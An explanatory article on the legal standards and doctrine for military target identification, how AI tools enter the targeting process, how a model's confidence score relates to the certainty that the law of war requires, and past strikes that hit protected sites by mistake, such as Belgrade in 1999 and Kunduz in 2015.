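# How reliable is AI-supplied target identification when military strikes risk hitting protected sites?

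## Protected sites and the steps from intelligence to a strike

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, permits attacks on military objectives such as barracks, ammunition stores and command posts, and forbids attacks on everything else. A protected site is any place that this law shields from attack, such as a school, hospital, mosque, block of flats or market.

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and with which weapon. Armed forces have been adding artificial intelligence to it since 2017, when the US Department of Defense began Project Maven to detect objects in surveillance imagery with machine learning. Some systems supply an identification, which means they label an object or person as a given kind of target or recommend a strike. Larger programs, known as decision-support systems, gather data and propose options to people who keep the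 authority to decide. Public debate about both kinds of system increased sharply after a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Whether such software makes a wrongful strike more or less likely depends on which judgement it supplies and who checks that judgement before launch.

### What the law protects

The main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which defines a military objective. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Both conditions refer to the present, so a barracks that the army gave up ten years ago does not qualify,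 even if it still looks military from above.

Several states that fight or prepare for wars are not party to the Protocol, among them the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey. However, the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* treats the test as customary law, which binds every state in both international and internal conflicts. The test's scope is open to some dispute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US instruction since superseded, withholds protection from sites that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". "War-sustaining" could include an oil industry that pays for a war, and many lawyers outside the United States reject that criterion.

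*Protected objects and property*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that all civilian objects have general protection and that specific rules reinforce it for a few of them, sometimes through a distinctive emblem such as the red cross.

Hospitals have the oldest of these reinforced protections. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2017), traces it to the Geneva Convention of 1864 and to an extension in 1977 that covered civilian medical units in all circumstances. A hospital loses protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from the roof or running a command post in the basement. Even then, the attacker must as a rule give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Treating wounded fighters and posting guards at the door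 are not harmful acts, so the presence of armed men at a hospital entrance is not in itself a reason to attack it.

Cultural property has separate rules. The 1954 Hague Convention forbids attacks on it except where military necessity imperatively requires them. Additional Protocol I forbids acts of hostility against historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. A small neighbourhood church or mosque may not qualify, but it still has the ordinary protection of a civilian object.

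Schools are ordinary civilian objects too. Under the Protocol, they are presumed to be in civilian use if there is doubt, but they have no emblem and no special right to a warning. If soldiers store weapons in a school, it can become a military objective for as long as that use lasts.

US practice treats schools more cautiously than the treaties require. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction sorts protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity. The more sensitive category includes schools, nurseries and orphanages, along with hospitals, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. The other includes housing, markets, stadiums, power stations and food stores.

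### Three questions about one building

People arguing over wrong strikes tend to treat three questions as one: what a building is, how people use it now, and whether a commander may lawfully strike it.

Sensors are best at identifying what a building is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, lists location, shape, size, appearance and heat or radar signature as physical characteristics, which the senses or a sensor can generally detect. It classes a target's activity and status as functional characteristics, which it describes as "often difficult to discern" and which analysts have to infer from known facts. By this account, which makes no reference to AI, how people use a building is harder to establish than what it looks like.

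Identifying a building's type does not establish its current use or whether a strike on it would be lawful. A former barracks where children now have lessons looks military but is used as a school, so it may not be attacked. A school where a unit has stacked rockets over the holidays is in military use, so a strike on it may be lawful. That depends on proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks even on military objectives when the expected harm to civilians, such as people living nearby, would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty to tell military objectives from civilian objects in the first place is called distinction.

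NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) sets out, in a single paragraph, the duties to direct attacks only at military objectives and to take all feasible precautions against civilian harm, and calls for particular care near sites on a no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that the obligation to minimise collateral damage derives from proportionality, not distinction. The difference matters in practice because an estimate of how many bystanders a bomb will hurt is evidence about proportionality and cannot correct a mistake about what the bomb is aimed at.

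### A planned strike, step by step

US doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six phases that staff may run partly in parallel. Planning begins with the commander's aims. Analysts then take an enemy capability such as air defence, divide it into components (radar sites, missile batteries, airfields), and look for the individual facilities whose loss would hurt the enemy most.

Once they have a candidate, they open a target record called an electronic target folder, which collects the intelligence, planning and legal information about the site under a single identifier. The folder is backed by a national database, called the Modernized Integrated Database in the 2015 instruction. Every facility in the database has a numerical code for its function, such as hospital, mosque, or primary or secondary school. Almost every later step in the process depends on that code being right.

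Target vetting checks that the intelligence behind a record is accurate, but it is not required for every target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the manual of standards for target development, set a timeframe for expedited vetting. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* described vetting under that manual as the way to get approval from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, with at least minimal entries on collateral damage due in the target folder beforehand. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 doctrine, however, makes vetting optional. The commander requests it when a target seems at high risk of being mischaracterised or may have a dual use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. That reasoning is fair, but it means that a wrong record that looks sound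 is the least likely to be vetted. The commander may also attack whatever the agencies conclude. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported the manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions".

Staff also compare the target with the no-strike list, which registers sites that nobody may attack without special authority. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, each regional command keeps such a list, checks it against its target lists whenever either changes, and verifies every target against the latest version before an attack. The first draft of the list comes from searching the same national database for the codes of protected functions. Allies, aid organisations, diplomats and military units then nominate further sites. The check is therefore only partly independent of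 the record it is meant to test. If the database codes a school as a barracks and nobody has nominated the school, the search will miss it and the comparison will show no conflict.

The instruction covers protected sites inside military bases. Staff must outline such a site as a separate facility, give it its own function code, and assume it hosts a protected function unless they can confirm otherwise. The clinic or school goes on the no-strike list, while the base around it goes on the target list.

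It also regulates how a site loses protection. Someone adds a second, "hostile" code to the site's record and moves the site from the no-strike list to a target list, and the command records the date and reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may approve the change, unless a higher authority has ruled otherwise. If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after twelve months, staff should work to remove the civilian entry from the database, though analysts keep it under review. When a site changes from military to civilian use, its protection depends largely on someone noticing and reporting the change.

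US analysts then estimate civilian harm, working through up to five levels. At each level they use test data on the weapon to draw a hazard area around the target, and look for protected sites inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they stop. If they find any, they go up a level and refine the choice of weapon, fuse or direction of attack. At the first three levels, the threshold is a less than 10 per cent chance that an unprotected person standing in the open is seriously wounded. At the fourth, it is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings. At the fifth, they estimate casualties, and if the figure exceeds the limit set for the operation, the case goes up for review, as far as the Secretary of Defense or the President.

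The method's stated gaps are unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. A larger limitation is that the analyst who produces the estimate is not primarily responsible for identifying the target. The estimate includes civilian casualties in a building with a recognised dual use, but it would omit pupils in a building recorded as purely military.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the imagery supporting the estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander granted a waiver because intelligence showed no sign of change. According to a footnote, this limit does not set a standard for how often the intelligence databases are updated. The estimate could therefore use a recent image while the description of the target was years old.

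Lawyers are involved at more than one stage. A validation board checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the operation's own limits on force). Military lawyers also advise the commander on the recommendations that follow. They can apply the two-part test and the limit on excessive harm, but only to the facts in the target folder.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends what is usually a ranked list of targets and a plan assigning aircraft and munitions to them. Particularly sensitive targets need a decision from the Secretary of Defense or the President. A strike can still be stopped after the list is approved. During mission planning, units are supposed to confirm that each target's location is accurate and that striking it still serves the commander's aims. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*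 (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers look at planned US targets once more in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Its account relies largely on unnamed former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign in Iran.

After the launch, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again. A separate assessment covers harm to civilians and their property.

### Targets that appear during an operation

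All this describes deliberate targeting, in which staff know the target in advance. Dynamic targeting handles targets that come up at short notice, normally within the current 24 hours, such as a moving missile launcher or a known site that nobody had scheduled for a strike. Staff find the object, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the result.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of target, but accept that a fleeting target may have a less detailed description before the attack. Staff must still check it against the no-strike list. They may skip the formal change of lists when intelligence confirms that the enemy is using a protected site and time is short, or when troops are taking fire from a protected site. The typical weakness for a fixed site on an old list is an outdated description, while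 for a vehicle that appeared ten minutes ago it is that too few people have looked at it for too short a time.

### Where AI can enter

Software was part of this process well before machine learning added new abilities. The 2015 instruction describes tools that query the database for protected sites and overlay the results on a commander's map, and it cautions that automated estimates need accurate plots of those sites.

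The first step is detection, in which a model finds and labels aircraft, vehicles or buildings in imagery. The labels are evidence of what each object is. Albergotti reports that US forces use AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and much less for static sites they have already identified. If that is right, detection models influence dynamic targeting more than they influence the lists of fixed sites.

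Later in the process, AI can help propose and rank targets. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir and now used in US targeting, can suggest targets and help staff decide on priorities, munitions and fuel. A suggested target is further from the raw evidence than a label on an image, because it also depends on assumptions about the site's function and value. The commander still has to decide whether the strike would be lawful.

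According to Albergotti, language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the Maven system. Such a model could also draft the entries in a target folder. The vetting staff and lawyers would then be reading the model's text as well as its sources, and would find it hard to see what the model had left out.

AI can also look for errors by comparing old and new satellite images or by searching public records for a clinic or school at the target's coordinates. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers who notice an anomaly before a strike commonly send the target to computer-vision software, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Used this way, the software checks only targets that a person has already flagged.

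## How certain a commander must be before striking

The law of war does not require a commander to be certain of a target. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as schools, houses and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

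The presumption in Article 52(3) helps only when the attacker has doubts about a target. An analyst whose target folder describes a building as a barracks, with a photograph to match, has no obvious reason to doubt it, even if the building became a school ten years ago. The pupils' protection then depends on Article 57, which requires attackers to verify targets even when they are confident.

What is feasible varies with the situation. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), a post on Articles of War, the law-of-war blog of the US Military Academy at West Point, the law professor Michael Schmitt reads "feasible" as allowing for operational factors such as the safety of the attacker's own troops. On this reading, an alternative weapon or tactic is not feasible if it would sacrifice military advantage. A patrol under fire from a house can therefore do little checking, while staff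 who put a fixed building on a target list weeks before a war can do a great deal.

Two human rights organisations argue that the United States failed in this duty at Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that US officers used outdated data to create the target coordinates. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* argues from video, satellite images and interviews that US authorities "could, and should, have known" the building was a school. Old data is good evidence of poor checking, but the breach is the failure to make checks that staff could have made, and outsiders seldom learn what those were. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, cautions that that law is ill suited to giving the public clarity immediately after an attack that kills civilians. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s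 Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that even the UN mission that concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran could have made a more convincing case.

### The American rule on doubt

The United States has not joined the Protocol, and for years its statements on doubt were hard to reconcile. Schmitt points out that in 1999 it became a party to a landmines treaty that repeats the text of Article 52(3), and that in 1997 the government had told the Senate this obligation was already customary law for all weapons. Yet the 2015 edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumed persons or objects to be civilian. Articles of War's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) quotes the manual as adding that, in doubtful cases, no rule inhibited commanders from acting on the information they had. Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption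 Misnomer* recalls the department's stated concern that a presumption would increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law. The department presumably thought an enemy could exploit such a rule by hiding among civilians.

Schmitt and two other lawyers, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, called the 2015 text mistaken and asked for a correction in 2016. The department made one in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, and the manual names civilian schools among its examples. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, described the presumption as a legal duty.

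The same section lets commanders attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other obligations to reduce incidental harm. A new section gives examples of common ways to verify a target. When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense stressed that the law does not prevent personnel from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts.

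The revision therefore told commanders to presume civilian status when in doubt, but did not say how much evidence overcomes that presumption. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, objected that doubt almost always exists, and that a legal adviser must now tell a commander to apply the presumption without being able to name the degree of certainty that overcomes it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, found the change in legal interpretation significant and its implementation confusing. Schmitt welcomed the revision but conceded that the word "presumption" might make US forces overcautious.

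Since then, some US military lawyers have pressed for looser readings of the law. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among those preparing for large-scale combat against a major power, who want to narrow the law's scope because they consider some of its limits unsustainable for commanders fighting fast and possibly for national survival. It is unclear whether this has led to any change in the 2023 wording. Even without a change, such lawyers would have considerable room for looser readings, because the text relies on the terms "good faith" and "circumstances".

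### Judged on what the commander could know

Courts judge a commander's decision by the situation as it reasonably appeared to the commander at the time, even if the facts turn out to have been different. The principle goes back to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated in late 1944. Rendulic told a US military tribunal at Nuremberg that he had honestly believed a Soviet attack was imminent, though he turned out to be wrong. Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors?* (2021) recounts that the judges acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because they had to view the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". As well as Rendulic's sincerity, the judges considered evidence of the military situation, including Finland's attempts to make peace with Russia and the Russian offensive of June 1944, according to the United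 Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949).

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) put more weight on reasonableness in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. Its trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), forbids attacking a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and available information, that the person is a combatant, so an honest but unreasonable belief is not enough.

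The judgment's better-known phrase, "reasonably well-informed person", concerns proportionality. The judges asked whether such a person, in the attacker's position and "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties, regardless of the actual toll. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's own summary of the case, reports that the tribunal found the attackers in one shelling had clearly expected excessive civilian harm when they planned it, even though half the victims were soldiers.

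"Reasonable use" seems to govern target identification too, since the judges required all feasible precautions to verify targets. That makes it a demanding standard, because it suggests that a commander cannot plead ignorance of a fact that was in an unopened file or on a school's public website. But commanders mostly know what analysts tell them. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss (2025) links analysts' work, and the cognitive biases that affect it, to the finding that a target is military, the proportionality estimate and the choice of precautions. A commander who acts reasonably on a folder that somebody else compiled carelessly can pass a test applied only to the person who gives the order, even though the institution failed to do what was feasible.

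### How much doubt bars an attack

The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 never settled how much doubt should bar an attack. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reviewed the negotiating records and found that delegates rejected amendments specifying what would end the presumption of civilian status for persons. Some delegates also wanted an exception for buildings in zones where opposing troops were in contact. The debates did little to clarify the threshold for objects. Schmitt and Schauss argue that no one can have meant for any doubt at all to bar an attack, since states have always attacked despite some doubt.

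Governments have since adopted their own wording. The British manual requires treating a person as a civilian only when there is "substantial doubt" about their status, and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss regard the stricter American standards as policy, which a government may relax without breaking the law.

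They also reject a single threshold. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. A strike may be lawful despite a significant likelihood of misidentification if disrupting enemy command during a battle is highly valuable, but the same uncertainty might rule out an attack on a low-ranking fighter. The 2023 manual is close to this position. It lists circumstances that may matter: the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians from an error, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected.

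Geoffrey Corn, another law professor, proposed fixed tiers in 2012, borrowed from the standards that US police must meet for searches and arrests. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the scheme, a commander needs only reasonable suspicion to strike soldiers and military equipment, and probable cause to strike objects in normal civilian use. Striking a civilian who is taking part in the fighting requires a preponderance of the evidence, and striking an unconventional target outside any battle zone requires something like clear and convincing proof. Tiers are easier to teach than a sliding scale, but US courts generally don't require better than even odds for probable cause, so that standard looks low for striking a school.

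### The sum behind the sliding scale

Schmitt and Schauss express their position as an inequality. An attack passes their test if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect is the product of the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and how far that destruction brings about the result the commander wants. The probability of causing the harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance of destruction.

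If the weapon is equally likely to destroy either kind of building, and destroying a real target is sure to have the intended effect, this reduces to a standard formula in decision theory. Let p be the probability that a site is military, A the cost of wrongly striking a civilian site and B the cost of wrongly sparing a military one. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because the harm arises only if the site is civilian. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × B. Striking is the better choice only when

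p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly hitting a school is nine times as bad as missing a barracks, a commander must be at least 90 per cent certain that a target is military before striking it. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and rises to 99 per cent if hitting the school is 99 times as bad. Even with a 90 per cent threshold, one in ten strikes launched at exactly that level of confidence will, on average, hit a civilian site.

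The terms left out can raise the certainty a commander needs before striking. Suppose A is still nine times B, and the planned weapon has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a hardened bunker but a 95 per cent chance of destroying an ordinary school mistaken for one. The commander must then be about 93 per cent certain that the target is a bunker. If the enemy has a spare bunker, so that destroying this one would achieve only half of the hoped-for effect, the required certainty rises to about 97 per cent.

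Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, and say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. This is a serious limitation, because whoever chooses the values of A and B determines how certain a commander must be. A commander who considers a wrongly bombed school three times as bad as a missed depot needs to be only 75 per cent certain that the target is a depot.

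The calculation can also permit strikes that most people would find appalling. If B is four times A, the commander needs to be only 20 per cent certain, and so may strike a site that is probably civilian. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects that any rule that merely balances military against humanitarian considerations would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. He argues that killing is morally worse than letting die, so the two kinds of error should not be weighed on the same scale.

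Haque would require at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. In his later version, as Schmitt and Schauss report it, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief. A single six-year-old photograph may point entirely one way and still not be substantial enough. Above this minimum, a commander must be more certain when less is at stake in sparing the target. If a person poses no immediate threat, Haque demands, except in rare cases, conclusive reason to believe that he or she is a combatant. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts the need for a threshold but would define it as a preponderance of the evidence, because tests of belief raise conceptual and practical problems. She thinks that weighing killing against letting die again above the threshold counts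 the same consideration twice.

Haque's rule concerns people and would need adapting for buildings. Still, the law seems closer to his view that there is a minimum level of certainty than to the bare calculation, which sets none. The *Galić* test of reasonable belief has no exception for very valuable targets. Schmitt himself, in the 2016 proposal with Hathaway and Lederman, wanted the manual to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever the preponderance of evidence points that way or the officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. That is hard to reconcile with a 20 per cent threshold. Both sides would require high certainty before a strike on a fixed building that poses no immediate threat, so their disagreement matters mainly for urgent and valuable targets.

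The law also differs from this calculation in other ways. Attacking at night, when a school is empty, lowers A and so the certainty the calculation requires, but an empty school is still a civilian object and the law still forbids making it the target. B may include only military advantage, so a government cannot count the political value of a quick success. A commander who is certain enough of the identification must still assess proportionality.

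### When another image is worth the wait

The same arithmetic can show when to delay. Suppose the evidence gives a 95 per cent chance that a site is military, and the harm of striking a civilian site (A) is again nine times the harm of sparing a military one (B). In units of B, the expected harm is 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, from striking now and 0.95 from holding fire, so striking has the lower expected harm. Now suppose a new image would reveal civilian use at 80 per cent of civilian sites and wrongly indicate it at 5 per cent of military ones.

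A commander who waits for the image, and strikes only if it shows nothing civilian, can still make two mistakes. The commander may strike a school that the image failed to show, an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 9, or 0.09. The commander may also spare a real barracks because the image wrongly showed something civilian, an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The total is about 0.14, compared with 0.45 for striking without waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay itself is smaller than the difference, which is nearly a third of the target's value.

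Because a building cannot move, delaying a strike on it by a day will usually do far less harm than that. The delay may do more harm when a missile crew is preparing to fire, or when the attack depends on surprise across many sites at once. The image must also be able to show how the building is being used. Children in the yard on a weekday morning could settle the question, but a picture of the roof taken during the school holidays adds almost no evidence.

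If a commander starts out 99.9 per cent confident that a target is military, an image suggesting civilian use would still leave the probability at about 98 per cent. That is above the threshold for striking, so the commander would strike anyway and the image would have no value. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the 99.9 per cent is right. If that figure comes from an outdated record that everyone trusts, the model gives no value to the check that would expose the mistake. Article 57 has no exemption for people who feel sure, which is perhaps the most useful difference between the law and the model.

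Delaying a strike sometimes endangers soldiers. Haque thinks they should accept whatever risk is necessary to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire. The British and American texts give more weight to the safety of one's own troops. This disagreement has little bearing on a cruise missile launched from hundreds of miles away at a building from which no one is firing.

### What a confidence score is worth in law

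An image-recognition model typically attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each label it produces. This score is a different quantity from the p in the formula, but an officer could easily mistake one for the other and compare a score of 0.95 for "barracks" with a 90 per cent bar.

The model's confidence score may be uncalibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the objects it scores at 0.95, about 95 per cent are what the label describes. If the true share is 80 per cent, the officer can be at most 80 per cent confident. For a label such as "barracks", that share also depends on how common barracks are among the buildings the model has scanned.

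Even a well-calibrated score usually reflects a building's appearance rather than its current use. In a hypothetical case, the model is right for 90 per cent of the buildings it scores at this level, and 15 per cent of the old barracks in the region have passed into civilian use. The chance that the building is a barracks still in military use is then 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. A flawless model would raise this only to 85 per cent, still below the required certainty, because better recognition of the building's outline cannot show what happens inside. The score also does not measure whether destroying the building would offer a definite military advantage, which is a further requirement of the legal definition.

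None of the legal standards described here gives a percentage, so no score can satisfy them by itself. A score is one piece of the information available at the time, and the test is whether a reasonable commander would rely on it for the particular question. That depends on whether the staff know how often the model has been right about similar buildings, in similar terrain and with similar sensors. Without those figures, they cannot explain why anyone should believe the score. Haque's second condition also applies, because a high score indicates which way the evidence points but not how much evidence there is.

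Relying on the score alone would also violate Article 57 wherever staff could feasibly have done more, such as looking at recent images, searching public records or asking an analyst who knows the town. Staff also need to watch for false corroboration. If the model labels a building a barracks from the same kind of overhead image that led an analyst to record it as one years ago, their agreement is weak evidence of how the building is used now.

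A score is more useful when a target's appearance largely shows whether it may be attacked. A tank or an air-defence radar is military by nature, so reliably identifying one comes close to showing that it may be attacked, although a wrecked tank or a decoy can still mislead. A score is least useful for buildings that have changed hands, because their appearance may not show who uses them now. Lawyers are still working out how to treat machine uncertainty. Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which is about weapons that use AI to select and engage targets themselves, reports that this was among the topics that drew significant discussion at a May 2025 symposium for lawyers and technical experts.

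A score that counts against a strike does not have to be as reliable as one used to justify it. If a model gives a supposed barracks a 40 per cent chance of being a school, the staff have a reason to doubt the target, even though the figure may be badly calibrated and the building may well be a barracks. A commander who attacked without investigating would struggle to claim reasonable use of the information available.

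## Errors in strikes decided without AI recommendations

Armed forces bombed protected sites by mistake long before software recommended targets. Any claim that AI makes such mistakes more or less common needs a comparison with strikes decided without it. Official inquiries describe a few of those strikes in detail, but governments mostly investigate errors that have embarrassed them, so the sample is skewed. These cases are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

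### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners thought the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the war effort.

In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a House committee how the embassy was mistaken for the directorate that was the intended target. The CIA knew the directorate's street address, but the bomber needed coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the directorate or the embassy's current site. The officer then estimated the directorate's position with techniques that the US military teaches for locating distant objects on the ground. These techniques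 are too imprecise for aiming bombs. The estimated position was the embassy's, about 300 metres from the directorate.

US officials had visited the embassy since its move in 1996, some CIA employees knew its location, and a 1997 intelligence report mentioned the address in passing. But nobody had entered the new address in the targeting databases, which still placed the embassy at its old site some four miles away, so when staff searched for sensitive buildings near the target, they found none.

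The reviewers never tested the location. Three CIA meetings considered the target without anyone asking how the officer had found it. The target folder contained no warning about the method, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed the coordinates were sound. Their database check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered, a process Tenet called circular. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, testified that senior officers did not normally question a target's location at the approval stage, but he thought they would have questioned this one if the folder had stated the method.

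One intelligence officer, who had learned of the target by chance, had doubts because he remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. He telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found information that evening that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he found the building on that night's list. He called Naples again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. The officers there say they thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target.

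The New York Times reported that the CIA's inspector general found the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded, and that many Chinese officials suspected a deliberate attack. Tenet and the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, both rejected that suspicion. Goss attributed the failed phone calls to simple miscommunication.

The CIA picked only this target in the whole campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), and had no written procedure for the task. But Tenet's explanation for the outdated databases applies much more widely. Agencies build them to catalogue targets, so places that nobody wants to bomb get little attention, and upkeep is often the first work they cut when resources are tight. The same neglect could leave an outdated location on file for any school or clinic that has moved.

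### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

Since October 2014, the US no-strike database had correctly listed the trauma hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. When the Taliban took the city in September 2015, MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several US and Afghan commands. On 3 October, a US AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for half an hour.

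U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes the events that led the gunship crew to the hospital. The gunship was supporting US special forces, whose Afghan partners planned to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound that the Taliban had occupied. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early without the usual briefing material, and one of the aircraft's communications systems failed on the way. Over the city, the crew took defensive measures to avoid an anti-aircraft threat, which made it harder to locate targets precisely. When they entered the compound's coordinates, they saw the middle of a field. They searched nearby for a likely complex and found the hospital, about 300 metres away.

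The navigator reported the mismatch and asked the air controller on the ground whether the large complex was the target. The controller asked his commander, who asked the Afghans, and the answer was yes within about 15 seconds. The Americans on the ground could not see the compound. The crew then reported nine men walking around it. The controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile, which violated the command's tactical guidance. The crew had seen no hostile act, and one crew member could not tell whether the men were carrying anything. The controller had judged the men hostile only because of how the building had been identified, so their supposed hostility was not evidence that it was the right building.

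The best chance to catch the error came when the aircraft moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate. A crew member entered the coordinates again and saw the real target, a different compound about 400 metres from the hospital. When the crew asked for a description, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side, and later confirmed that the building to hit was T-shaped. The hospital fitted this description well enough, and the crew went back to treating it as the target. They trusted a loose description over the coordinates, although one of them complained that the controller was "being very vague".

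The crew also rightly asked which rule of engagement authorised the attack, and accepted the controller's incorrect answer of collective self-defence. That rule did not cover the commander's aim, which was to weaken the target ahead of the Afghan operation.

The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and fired 211 rounds. They never compared its coordinates with the no-strike list. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says that they had no ready access to the list during the strike and that the hospital had no emblem readily visible at night. MSF began alerting US officials 11 minutes after the first round, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to work out which building the gunship was hitting.

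The investigators counted 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. Central Command blamed human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures, and identified 16 service members to be considered for discipline. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but did not call the strike a war crime because no one had intended to hit a hospital.

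*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reported that Meinie Nicolai, the president of MSF Belgium, found it incomprehensible that nobody had called off the attack in the circumstances the US military described. The investigators' account supports her. The crew's coordinates led to a field and then to a different compound, and they had seen nothing hostile at the hospital, so delaying the strike would probably have done little harm.

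### The mosque at al-Jinah, 2017

On 16 March 2017, weeks before the Pentagon set up Project Maven, US aircraft bombed a building at al-Jinah in northern Syria, where they believed al-Qaeda leaders were meeting. The Pentagon at first denied hitting a mosque. Its spokesman told The Intercept (2017) that US forces had surveilled the area extensively, and officials described the building as a partly built community meeting hall.

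In June, the investigating officer, Brigadier General Paul Bontrager, conceded that the building belonged to a religious complex. The Pentagon did not publish his report. Airwars (2017), a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, posted the transcript of his press briefing and called it the only official documentation of the US investigation.

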